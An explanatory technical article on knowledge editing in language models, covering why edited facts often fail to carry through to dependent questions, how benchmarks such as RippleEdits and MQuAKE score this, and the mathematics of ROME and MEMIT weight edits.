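# Why edited facts fail to carry through to their consequences: weight editing compared with retrieval and in-context editing

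## What it means to edit a fact and test its consequences

Model editing, or knowledge editing, is a group of techniques for changing particular facts in a language model after training. A language model predicts how a text continues, and predicting well requires facts. To correctly continue "The Space Needle is located in the city of", for example, a model has to produce "Seattle". Some of the facts a model learns in training are wrong, and others go out of date, as when a country elects a new president.

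Retraining a large model to update a few such facts would cost far too much. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new text, is cheaper. But as Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), it still takes a good deal of computing, and the plain version does nothing to protect what the model has already learned. Editing aims to change only the chosen fact, so that the model names the new president but still gives the same answer about the British prime minister. In *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), Yao, Wang and colleagues also raise the possibility of using editing to address private or harmful material in a model.

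Changing one fact usually changes others. If an edit changes which university a man attended, the city where he studied probably changes too. A model that gives the new university but the old city reflects only part of the correction. Portability tests whether a model also correctly answers other questions that depend on the edited fact.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Watts Humphrey, attended, Trinity College). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, and is written as $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$.

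### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises all of them. The vector that a model holds at one token after one layer is a hidden state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the revision as a sum:

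$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from token $i$ and the tokens before it. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately. Roughly speaking, the MLP adds information from its own weights, the numbers set during training, which is why so many editing methods target MLPs. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

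The layers run in a fixed order, so within a single pass an earlier layer cannot use what a later layer adds. This matters a good deal for questions that need two facts in a row.

### Ways to change a fact

Weight editing, which changes the model's own parameters, has three main forms. Locate-then-edit methods identify the layers where a fact seems to be stored and compute a targeted change to them. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng and colleagues, changes one MLP matrix in a single layer so that the subject's name produces the new object. MEMIT works across several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once, and AlphaEdit adds constraints to limit side effects. Learned editors, such as MEND, use a second network, trained beforehand, to turn the raw fine-tuning update into a better one. The third form is fine-tuning, which editing researchers often restrict to a single layer.

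Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. Some add new parameters, such as the neurons T-Patcher adds to the last layer for each mistake it fixes. External-memory methods store the edits outside the model. SERAC, one of these methods, uses a classifier to check each question against the stored edits and sends any match to a second, smaller model. In-context editing puts the new fact into the prompt. IKE does this and also includes worked examples of when to apply a new fact and when to ignore it. If the prompt cannot hold every edit, the system must first search a store for the relevant ones, which makes the method retrieval-based editing.

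The boundaries between these families are loose. Yao and colleagues classify a method called GRACE under added parameters, whereas Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, count it as external memory. Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether looking up information counts as editing. Wang and colleagues accept external memory as a form of editing but exclude general retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents to help it answer, because it does not update the knowledge inside the model. That description is fair, but the tests below measure only answers, and someone who wants correct answers may not care where the correction is stored.

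A weight edit does not slow the model down when it answers a question. Ren and colleagues found that external methods generally do, because they add a search or a longer prompt. However, in-context editing works even on a commercial model whose weights the user cannot access.

### The first three scores

Before portability was introduced, researchers judged an edit on three properties, and Yao and colleagues give a formula for each. In these formulas, $f_\theta$ is the model before the edit, $f_{\theta_e}$ is the model after it, $x_e$ is the question whose answer the edit changes, and $y_e$ is the new answer.

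Edit success, which they call reliability, is accuracy on the edited question itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y') \sim \{(x_e,y_e)\}}\; \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x') = y'\}$$

The argmax is the edited model's most probable answer. $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. The expression is therefore the share of edited facts that the model outputs in response to a direct question.

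Generalization is the same calculation on a different set of questions, the "equivalence neighbourhood" $N(x_e,y_e)$, which in practice means paraphrases:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y') \sim N(x_e,y_e)}\; \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x') = y'\}$$

Locality uses questions outside the scope of the edit, $O(x_e,y_e)$, and compares the edited model with its former self:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y') \sim O(x_e,y_e)}\; \mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x') = f_\theta(y \mid x')\}$$

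Those last braces don't include the correct answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to an unrelated question before and after the edit still gets a full locality score. This is appropriate because the edit wasn't supposed to change that answer. Out-of-scope questions can also concern the edited subject. In one test that Yao and colleagues built, an edit changes the basketball player Grant Hill's sport to soccer, and the model's answer about his country has to stay the same.

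### From paraphrases to implications

A model can do well on all three scores and still tie the new fact to one particular name. Jacques Thibodeau showed this in *But is it really in Rome?* (2022), a blog post about ROME based mostly on tests with the early model GPT-2. He started from a well-known demonstration edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model gave directions past the Colosseum, which looks like real understanding of the move. But it completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", and it still gave "Eiffel Tower" for the famous tower in Paris.

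Edits also failed to carry through when a prompt described a person instead of naming them. Thibodeau changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, then asked for the mother tongue of the lead actress in one of her films. The model answered French, as it had before the edit. After Thibodeau changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French, the model answered French whenever the prompt contained Bezos's name, but Spanish for "the founder of Amazon". Thibodeau tried only a handful of prompts on old, small models and called some of his results finicky, but they were enough to support his recommendation that a good benchmark for editing should cover such cases.

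The idea had a forerunner. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) already listed, among its measures of a successful update, how often the change reached statements that follow logically from the updated one. It was Thibodeau's post, however, that Yao and colleagues cited when they proposed portability as a fourth score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y') \sim P(x_e,y_e)}\; \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x') = y'\}$$

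This measure uses the same formula as edit success but applies it to a new set of questions, $P(x_e,y_e)$, whose answers depend on the edited fact. What it tests depends on how one chooses that set.

Their main example changes the university Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The table shows what the model is asked for each score. The paraphrase and the unrelated question are illustrations and do not come from the dataset.

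| Score | Question | Right answer before the edit | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | What university did Watts Humphrey attend? | Trinity College | University of Michigan |
| Generalization | At which university did Watts Humphrey study? | Trinity College | University of Michigan |
| Locality | Who painted the Mona Lisa? | Leonardo da Vinci | Leonardo da Vinci |
| Portability | Which city did Watts Humphrey live in during his university studies? | Dublin | Ann Arbor |

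The question about the city mentions no university. Answering it takes two facts in sequence: Humphrey attended the University of Michigan, and the University of Michigan is in Ann Arbor. The edit supplies the first. The second was in the model all along, and nobody has edited anything about Ann Arbor. The university is the bridge entity, the unstated middle item that joins the two facts, and a question of this shape is a two-hop question. (Yao and colleagues call it "one-hop", because they count only the step beyond the edit.)

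The example also shows a gap in the older scheme. The general definition of editing that Yao and colleagues start from sorts questions into in-scope questions, which should now get the new answer $y_e$, and out-of-scope questions, which should keep the old answer. The "Ann Arbor" question fits neither group, because its answer has to change to something that appears nowhere in the edit request.

For the test to be fair, the model must already have the second fact. If it could not place the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor before the edit, we could learn nothing about editing from its failure afterwards. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write the questions from linked triples such as (University of Michigan, located in, Ann Arbor), filtered out triples that the models lacked, and had people check the rest. Their filter was lenient, because a triple passed if the right object was among the model's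 ten most probable answers, even if it was not the first. Some of the failures on two-hop questions may therefore be due to weak recall of the second fact.

Yao and colleagues added two other kinds of question. A reversed question starts from the new object and asks for the subject. If an edit makes the Wenxi Emperor the spouse of Wenxiu, the answer to "Who is married to the Wenxi Emperor?" should be Wenxiu. This works only for one-to-one relations. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, "What is in Rome?" has thousands of right answers. Yao and colleagues say they chose their relations with this in mind, but another of their examples is weaker. An edit makes Babur the father of Nebaioth, and the test then expects "Nebaioth" as the son of Babur. A father can have several sons, so a model that names a different one has not necessarily missed the edit.

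An alias question tests the edited fact using a different name for its subject. After an edit to the answer for "In what living being can PRDM16 be found?", the alias question replaces "PRDM16" with "PR domain containing 16", the gene's longer name. The correct answer is the new object, so the question could also be treated as a hard paraphrase. Yao and colleagues class it under portability because ordinary paraphrases tend to reword the relation but keep the subject's name, and Thibodeau's edits depended on that name.

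Methods that had looked equally good performed differently on the new questions. On GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, ROME's edits succeeded about 99% of the time, but the edited model answered only about half of the two-hop questions correctly.

### What the formulas leave open

The formulas use the answer that a model rates most probable. Most answers are several tokens long, so the scores depend very much on how one compares them. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a common measure, which is the share of tokens in the expected answer that the model ranks first at their position.

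This usually goes together with teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question and reads off the model's predictions for all the answer tokens in a single pass. Each prediction therefore follows the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model would have written itself. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), Ye, Yang and colleagues quote a portability item where the model has to complete a sentence about the position held by someone's father with "deputy high court judge". A model that would never have begun with "deputy" may still predict "judge" after being given "deputy high court", and so get partial credit for an answer it would not have given.

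In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such conventions inflate reported success. They used six methods to edit Llama-2-7b-chat to correct its answers to questions it had got wrong, let the edited model write its own answers until it stopped, and had another model judge them. Edit success averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. They attributed the gap to teacher forcing and to cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors the model would have made after that point. They did not study portability, but the usual portability score relies on the same token matching, so it could be inflated in the same way.

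The standard test can also understate what an edited model can do. It has the model complete a bare sentence, with no room to work anything out, whereas people mostly use models in chat. Ye and colleagues put two-hop questions to edited models as ordinary chat messages. A judge model gave Qwen3.5-9B, edited with ROME, full marks in 56.7% of cases and no marks in 24.2%. In about four-fifths of its correct answers, Qwen wrote out the first fact and then the second. So a model with a low portability score may be unable to chain the facts silently but able to do so when it can write out the steps. Whether that counts as a success for the edit depends on how the model will be used.

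Many methods have no portability score of either sort. Ren and colleagues listed 14 methods, and the original papers for 12 of them reported no such test. The list includes ROME and MEND, which are older than the metric, but also later methods such as AnyEdit (2025). The scores that exist may not measure the same thing. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) computes portability from two-hop questions alone on two older datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact, but averages over alias, reasoning and logical-generalization questions on two newer ones. A method that handles new names but fails at chaining facts would score reasonably well on the newer datasets and poorly on the older ones.

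## Which other answers should change when one fact changes

The edit request supplies the right answer for edit success, and the unedited model supplies the right answers for locality. For portability, someone has to work out which other questions the edit affects and what their new answers are, and there is no clear point at which to stop. If Watts Humphrey went to Michigan instead of Trinity, he had different teachers and probably different friends. The right answers also depend on what else is stored in the model. A model that wrongly placed the University of Michigan in Detroit would be consistent in answering that Humphrey had lived in Detroit.

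In practice, the people who build test datasets make these decisions, and they have made them in rather different ways.

### Six criteria for one edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024), treat a model's factual knowledge as a knowledge graph, a network of triples in which the object of one can be the subject of another. An edit $\delta$ replaces or adds one triple. Its ripple effects, $R(\delta)$, are all the triples that the model must then add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. The severity of the edit is the number of these triples, $|R(\delta)|$. For example, moving Rome from Italy to France is severe because it also changes the Colosseum's country and presumably the city's language, while giving the musician Prince another sibling is mild. Edits to famous subjects tend to be more severe.

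(Some researchers use the term differently. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024), "ripple effect" means unwanted damage to other knowledge, which is nearly the opposite.)

Since $R(\delta)$ can be huge, Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, which the table applies to an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

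| Criterion | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe |
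| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Logical generalization depends on the logic of the edited relation. The sibling relation holds in both directions, for example, and a building located in a city is also located in that city's country. Compositionality I and II both use two-hop questions. In compositionality I, the edited fact is the first hop, as in the question about Humphrey's city. In compositionality II, it is the second hop, because the model must first work out that the question is about Prince.

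The researchers generated the questions from Wikidata, a public database of triples, using hand-written rules. For each of 54 relations $r$, they listed the other relations that depend on it, a set they call $D_r$. The list for "mother" includes sibling, brother, sister, aunt and uncle. They then wrote a rule for finding each dependent relation's new answer, and a program applies these rules to generate the logical-generalization questions. For relation specificity, the program uses the subject's facts whose relations are not on the list, assuming these stay the same. It builds compositionality questions by looking up facts about the new object, or facts that have the edited subject as their object. Templates turn the results into English, giving roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit.

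A great deal therefore depends on the lists, which aren't easy to get right. One of Cohen and colleagues' example rules is that if two people are siblings, the mother of one is the mother of the other. Read literally, this rule makes Carminowe's mother Prince's mother. Yet in their example of relation specificity, Prince's mother stays the same. The edit is consistent with three outcomes: Prince's mother changes, Carminowe's mother changes because he is another child of Prince's mother, or neither changes because the two are half-brothers.

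A manual check of 200 questions would not have caught this. The researchers found every question sound, but they checked only that the types matched, so that a question about a capital has a city as its answer, and not whether the answer should change. They also say it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

### Longer chains and other kinds of reasoning

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests chains of facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to who is married to the prime minister should change too. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) later audited the dataset and described how it works. Its builders cut Wikidata down to 37 common relations and the most common fifth of its entities, then followed the remaining links to form chains of two, three or four steps. Each chain is one test case, and an edit changes the object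 of at least one step. GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of the question for each chain, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly. The dataset includes MQuAKE-CF, which has 9,171 cases with invented edits, and MQuAKE-T, which has 1,868 cases based on real changes.

This procedure needs no hand-written rules about which relations depend on which, because every answer comes from following the chain. However, some chains lost information when they were turned into English questions. One chain runs from Albert Mohler to his employer to the employer's religion, but all three versions of the question ask only about Mohler's own religion. An edit to his employer should change the answer at the end of the chain, but it doesn't change the answer to the question as written. Zhong and colleagues found this kind of missing information in 672 of the 3,000 cases that most researchers use.

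In *Propagation and Pitfalls* (2024), Hua, Guo and colleagues object that MQuAKE's questions spell out every step, while the questions people ask often don't. Their dataset, ReCoE, has 5,037 questions that require superlatives, comparisons, sorting, counting, addition or subtraction. For example, the answer to which city is the largest in British Columbia depends on the sizes of several cities that the question doesn't name.

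To build each test case, Hua and colleagues took a question with a true answer and had the language model Claude propose a false answer, along with facts about both answers. They then changed the facts to make the false answer correct. For example, if the question was whether the Chicago Blackhawks or the Pittsburgh Penguins had won more Stanley Cups, they swapped the two teams' records. For counting questions, they changed the numbers directly. They dropped cases where a swap would create a contradiction, and scored each method by how often the edited model switched from the true answer to the planned false one.

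Working backwards guarantees that the test question has a definite answer, but other questions about the same edit may not have one. For example, if an edit gives the Blackhawks' titles to the Penguins, it isn't clear who won the Stanley Cup in a particular year. *COMPKE* (2025) adds edits that replace a whole set of objects at once, such as the managers of Microsoft. It, too, had to filter out edits that conflicted with each other.

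### Editing as belief revision

These datasets all rely on each edit having a right set of consequences, but Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often no one could specify such a set. They see editing as a form of belief revision, an old problem in philosophy about how a rational person should change their beliefs on learning something new. The person can add information that contradicts none of their beliefs, but otherwise they have to give up an old belief, and logic alone does not determine which. The classical theory recommends giving up whichever belief has the least explanatory power and informational value, but philosophers have never agreed on a standard for deciding this.

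Suppose you learn from a reliable source that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. To test a model edited with this fact, a researcher would need to know what probability it should now assign to Obama being American, and there is no agreed answer. Ordinary edits can raise the same problem. For example, an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street leaves open where he lives now.

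Two people who start with different beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so a surprising answer after an edit is not always a mistake. Hase and colleagues also point out that many consequences are a matter of degree. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, we should change our estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much.

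Counterfactual edits, which replace a true fact with a false one, are especially prone to these problems. Suppose an edit makes Swedish the official language of Japan. If parliament passed a law last year making the change, hardly anyone in Osaka speaks Swedish. If Sweden colonized Japan centuries ago, perhaps most people there do, and many other facts about Japanese history are also wrong. Assuming Toyota still has its headquarters in Japan, the edit determines the official language of the country where Toyota is based, but not what children there speak at home or what language the newspapers use.

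So some questions are much safer than others, and two-hop questions that only substitute one object for another are among the safest. But even these assume that everything else stays fixed. Cohen and colleagues mention an edit that makes London the capital of France. Their rule for compositionality I, applied mechanically, would place the capital of France in the United Kingdom. A model that answered "France" would be marked wrong, even though that is the more natural conclusion.

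An experiment by Hase and colleagues suggests that badly specified tests are not the only reason edited models fail portability tests. They used an artificial world where they could calculate the right answers exactly. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and made some relations depend on others, so that a person's place of education, for example, affected their probable occupation. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from these facts and trained a small transformer on them from scratch.

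For comparison they built an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which counts the same sentences and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Its belief about a dependent fact is

$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

Here $s$ is a person, $r_u$ is "educated at", $o_u$ is a possible school, $r_d$ is "occupation" and $o_d$ is a possible job. For each school, the reasoner multiplies the share of former students who do that job by the probability that this person went there, then adds up the results. It treats an edit as evidence about the school, equivalent to seeing the new sentence either 1,000 times or just often enough to make it at least 95% probable.

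Hase and colleagues then edited the transformer with a light form of fine-tuning. In one case they changed where Grace Stone Coates was educated, which in this world should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new school but not the new occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed a dependent answer, it got the edited fact right every time but the dependent fact right only 1% of the time. Before the edits, it had agreed with the Bayesian reasoner on 97% of those dependent facts, so it had mostly learned them.

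The model had only 83 million parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger one might do better. They also tested only one editing method. Still, the failure was almost total in a setting with indisputable right answers.

### Realistic updates

One reply to the belief-revision argument is that people mostly want to edit in things that have happened. Hase and colleagues themselves suggest testing with facts that postdate a model's training data. MQuAKE-T uses real changes, and RippleEdits includes 2,000 edits drawn from recent updates to Wikidata. Researchers can look up the consequences of a real change instead of imagining them. For example, Lionel Messi joined Inter Miami, so he now plays in Major League Soccer.

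This helps a good deal, but an answer can still be true without following from the edit. Cohen and colleagues also count Messi's country of residence among the facts his transfer might change. He probably did move, but someone who knew only about the transfer could not be sure.

In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that the uncertainty arises because an edit doesn't specify which old facts to hold fixed. They call those facts the deduction anchor, and everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together the editing boundary. If the anchor is empty, little follows beyond paraphrases of the edit. If it contains every old fact that the edit does not directly contradict, the result can be inconsistent. For example, an edit that puts Lyon near Osaka is compatible with Lyon being in France or with Osaka being in Japan, but not with both. Liu and colleagues attribute the assumption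 that all such facts stay fixed to RippleEdits, which seems a little harsh, since the $D_r$ lists are an attempt to choose which old facts to give up.

When they put edits of this kind into a prompt, models became less certain which country the first city was in. Their remedy is to describe the event that caused a change as well as its result. GPT-3.5 discarded edits that could not happen in the future and wrote a short account of how each of the others came about. Llama-2-7B-Chat was generally more certain of its answers to related questions when given the account instead of the bare fact. Its greater certainty does not necessarily mean it was more accurate, and GPT-3.5 both invented the events and decided what followed from them. The dataset does allow for open questions, though, since at least one of the five questions for each edit has no determinate answer and the model should reply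 that it doesn't know.

A more recent experiment also suggests that explanations matter. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made an unedited model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, begin its reply with a counterfactual statement and then continue freely. The model contradicted the statement 95.6% of the time. When the prompt explained how the change had come about, for example that the Eiffel Tower was moved to Rome under a diplomatic agreement, the rate fell to 6.6%. Li and colleagues take the contradictions as evidence that isolated facts clash with the rest of a model's knowledge. That may be so, but most users would also want a model to correct a falsehood in its own reply, and the explanation supplies a reason to believe the statement that is missing when the statement appears alone.

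### Where locality ends and portability begins

Every fact near an edit should either change or stay the same, so putting any fact in the wrong group affects both the portability and locality scores. Researchers now often divide the RippleEdits criteria between the two. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), for example, counts aliasing, logical generalization and reasoning as portability, and forgetfulness (essentially preservation) and relation specificity as locality. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) also uses relation specificity to measure locality. Whether a question about Prince's mother counts towards portability or locality therefore depends on whether "mother" is on the list for "sibling".

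In *UniEdit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a structural rule to decide which answers should change, which lets them generate 311,000 entries without writing dependency lists. An answer should reflect the edit if the chain of facts behind the question includes the whole edited triple. Otherwise the old answer should stand, even if the chain includes part of the triple. A question about Grace Stone Coates's occupation therefore tests locality, because it shares only her name with the edit to her education. A model that changed its answer to "politician" would be marked wrong in *UniEdit* but right under Hase and colleagues' scoring.

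Sometimes the label is wrong. One MQuAKE case makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen. Another case, which counts as unedited, also depends on his citizenship but keeps the old answer. A model that carries the edit through correctly is therefore marked wrong on the second case. Zhong and colleagues found that editing 100 of the 3,000 commonly used cases made the labels of 2,013 others unreliable in this way. The original evaluation avoided this problem by testing only the edited cases. But when all 3,000 edits are in force, 998 cases have labels that conflict with another edit.

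These errors favour methods whose edits don't spread. They could well change how methods rank, because methods that carry edits through to their consequences tend to do worse at preserving other knowledge. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), training only on edited facts from a corrected version of MQuAKE gave good results on their consequences but damaged unedited knowledge. Training only on unedited facts had the opposite effect. *Precise Localization of Memories* disregards locality scores when edit success is low, since a model that hasn't learned an edit at all scores 100% on locality. A model that has learned the new fact but none of its consequences keeps much of the same advantage, and its edit-success score won't show the problem.

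## How weight edits store a new fact

A weight edit changes parameters that the model also uses for many other facts. What else the edit affects depends on which parameters the method changes and by how much. ROME is the clearest example because a short formula describes its entire change to the weights.

### ROME

Meng and colleagues first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They gave the model prompts such as the one about the Space Needle, then repeated each prompt with random noise added to the subject's name. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its original value. Restoring the state at the last token of the name, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs at that token had a much larger effect than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs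 in the middle layers supply facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

Each MLP has two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming hidden state into a long vector $k$, the key. The second, $W$, turns the key into a value $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the hidden state. ROME treats $W$ as a memory in which the key for Watts Humphrey returns information about him, including where he studied. To edit that fact, ROME computes a key $k_*$ for Humphrey and a new value $v_*$, then replaces $W$ with a matrix $W'$ that turns $k_*$ into $v_*$.

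To get the key, ROME has the model generate 50 random snippets of two to ten tokens, puts the subject's name after each one, and averages the keys at the last token of the name:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $x_j$ is a snippet and $s$ is the name. The key is computed without the relation. Including the relation, as in "Watts Humphrey attended", wouldn't change the key, because "attended" comes after the name and each token draws only on earlier tokens. The key therefore identifies Humphrey but not which fact about him is being queried.

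The value has to supply the rest. ROME uses gradient descent to find a vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if the MLP output it at the end of the name:

$$v_* = \operatorname{argmin}_z \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

$P$ gives the original model's predictions, and $P_z$ gives its predictions with $z$ in place of the MLP's output. No weights change at this stage. The prompt $p$ is "Watts Humphrey attended", so the logarithm rewards a high probability for "University of Michigan". The KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, penalizes changes in how the model completes the prompt $p'$, "Watts Humphrey is a".

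The last step is to find $W'$. Let the columns of $K$ and $V$ be the layer's existing keys and values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made $W$ the best least-squares fit to them, which means that

$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

They want the $W'$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible while satisfying $W'k_* = v_*$ exactly. Adding this requirement with a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$, gives

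$$W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the previous equation and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$. Since $C$ is symmetric,

$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and setting the result equal to $v_*$ then gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the target value and the value the layer currently returns. The change to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives ROME its name. Nobody has a full list of a model's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The inverse of $C$ gives less weight to directions that many keys share, which limits how much the edit disturbs other facts.

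The same formula gives the effect on any other key $k$:

$$W'k - Wk = p(k_*, k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad p(k_*, k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, use this ratio $p$ to study how edits interfere with other facts. An edit adds the same vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, to the output for every key, scaled by an amount that depends on the key.

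### A two-dimensional example

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each and $C$ is the identity matrix. Then $p(k_*, k) = k_*^T k$ when $k_*$ has length one. Humphrey's key is $k_* = (1, 0)$. Another form of his name, "Watts S. Humphrey", has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the University of Michigan has the key $(0, 1)$. In the values, the first number favours the answer "Trinity College" and the second favours "University of Michigan".

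Before the edit, both forms of the name return $(1, 0)$. The edit should make Humphrey's key return $v_* = (0, 1)$, so $\Lambda = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$ and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac{1}{3} \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac{1}{3} \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Name in the question | Key | Share of the change | Value before | Value after |
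|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts Humphrey | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Watts S. Humphrey | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| University of Michigan | (0, 1) | 0 | (⅓, 0) | (⅓, 0) |

(The ⅓ has no meaning. It comes from fitting both forms of the name into two dimensions.)

The alias receives 0.8 of the change, which is enough here for the model to answer "Michigan". With more dimensions, an alias could return the same old value but receive only 0.4 of the change. Its new value would be $(0.6, 0.4)$, and the model would still answer "Trinity College". The edit adds a vector that outweighs the old answer for keys close enough to $k_*$, but it doesn't erase the old fact, so other keys can still return the old answer.

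The edit doesn't affect a question that starts from the university. Even if it did, it wouldn't help much, because the added vector makes "University of Michigan" a more likely answer, and the right answer to a reversed question is Humphrey. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in one direction only. In their example, the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with the landmark and the city swapped, so changing both takes two edits.

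Conversely, every question that starts with Humphrey's name receives the full change, whether it asks about his university or his birthplace. Whether the new information affects the answer then depends on the rest of the model. This may be why edits show up readily in free text about their subject. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model wrote that he had often worked with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister.

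### How real keys behave

Real keys have thousands of numbers, $C$ is not the identity, and different subjects' keys are not exactly at right angles. Hu and colleagues calculated $p$ for pairs of facts in six families of models, including GPT-J and Llama-3. Most values were close to zero, but in every layer they examined some were well away from it. A single edit therefore slightly affects unrelated facts, and these effects add up over many edits. Facts were more separate in larger models.

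The example's figure of 0.8 for an alias also looks too high. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the similarity between keys in LLaMA-2 after allowing for $C$, on a scale where the original name scores 1. For each of 100 edits, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten other forms of the subject's name. Their similarity to the original generally fell below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. This fits the failures the paper describes, such as an edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica but often stops working when the question says "Republic of Slovenia". Some unrelated names, such as Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, had keys that were too close to each other.

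To fix this, Yan and colleagues trained a small add-on module that gives similar keys to different forms of a name. In their tests with reworded or shuffled names and long contexts, the module raised success by up to 66.4 percentage points. This is fairly strong evidence that mismatched keys cause many of these failures.

The two-dimensional picture also applies only up to the edited layer. Later layers are nonlinear, so 0.4 of the change in a value does not necessarily produce 0.4 of the change in an answer. ROME assumes that the last token of a name matters most, but Meng and colleagues found exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the model retrieved the manufacturer mainly at the word "Windows".

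### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, from Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, the main difference in their objectives is that ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimizes the squared error. That turns many edits into a single least-squares problem, with the solution

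$$\Delta = RK_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

$\Delta$ is the change to $W$, the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the edited subjects, and $R$ contains the differences between the new values and the current ones. $C_0$ serves the same purpose as $C$, but includes a constant multiplier that sets how strongly MEMIT protects old facts.

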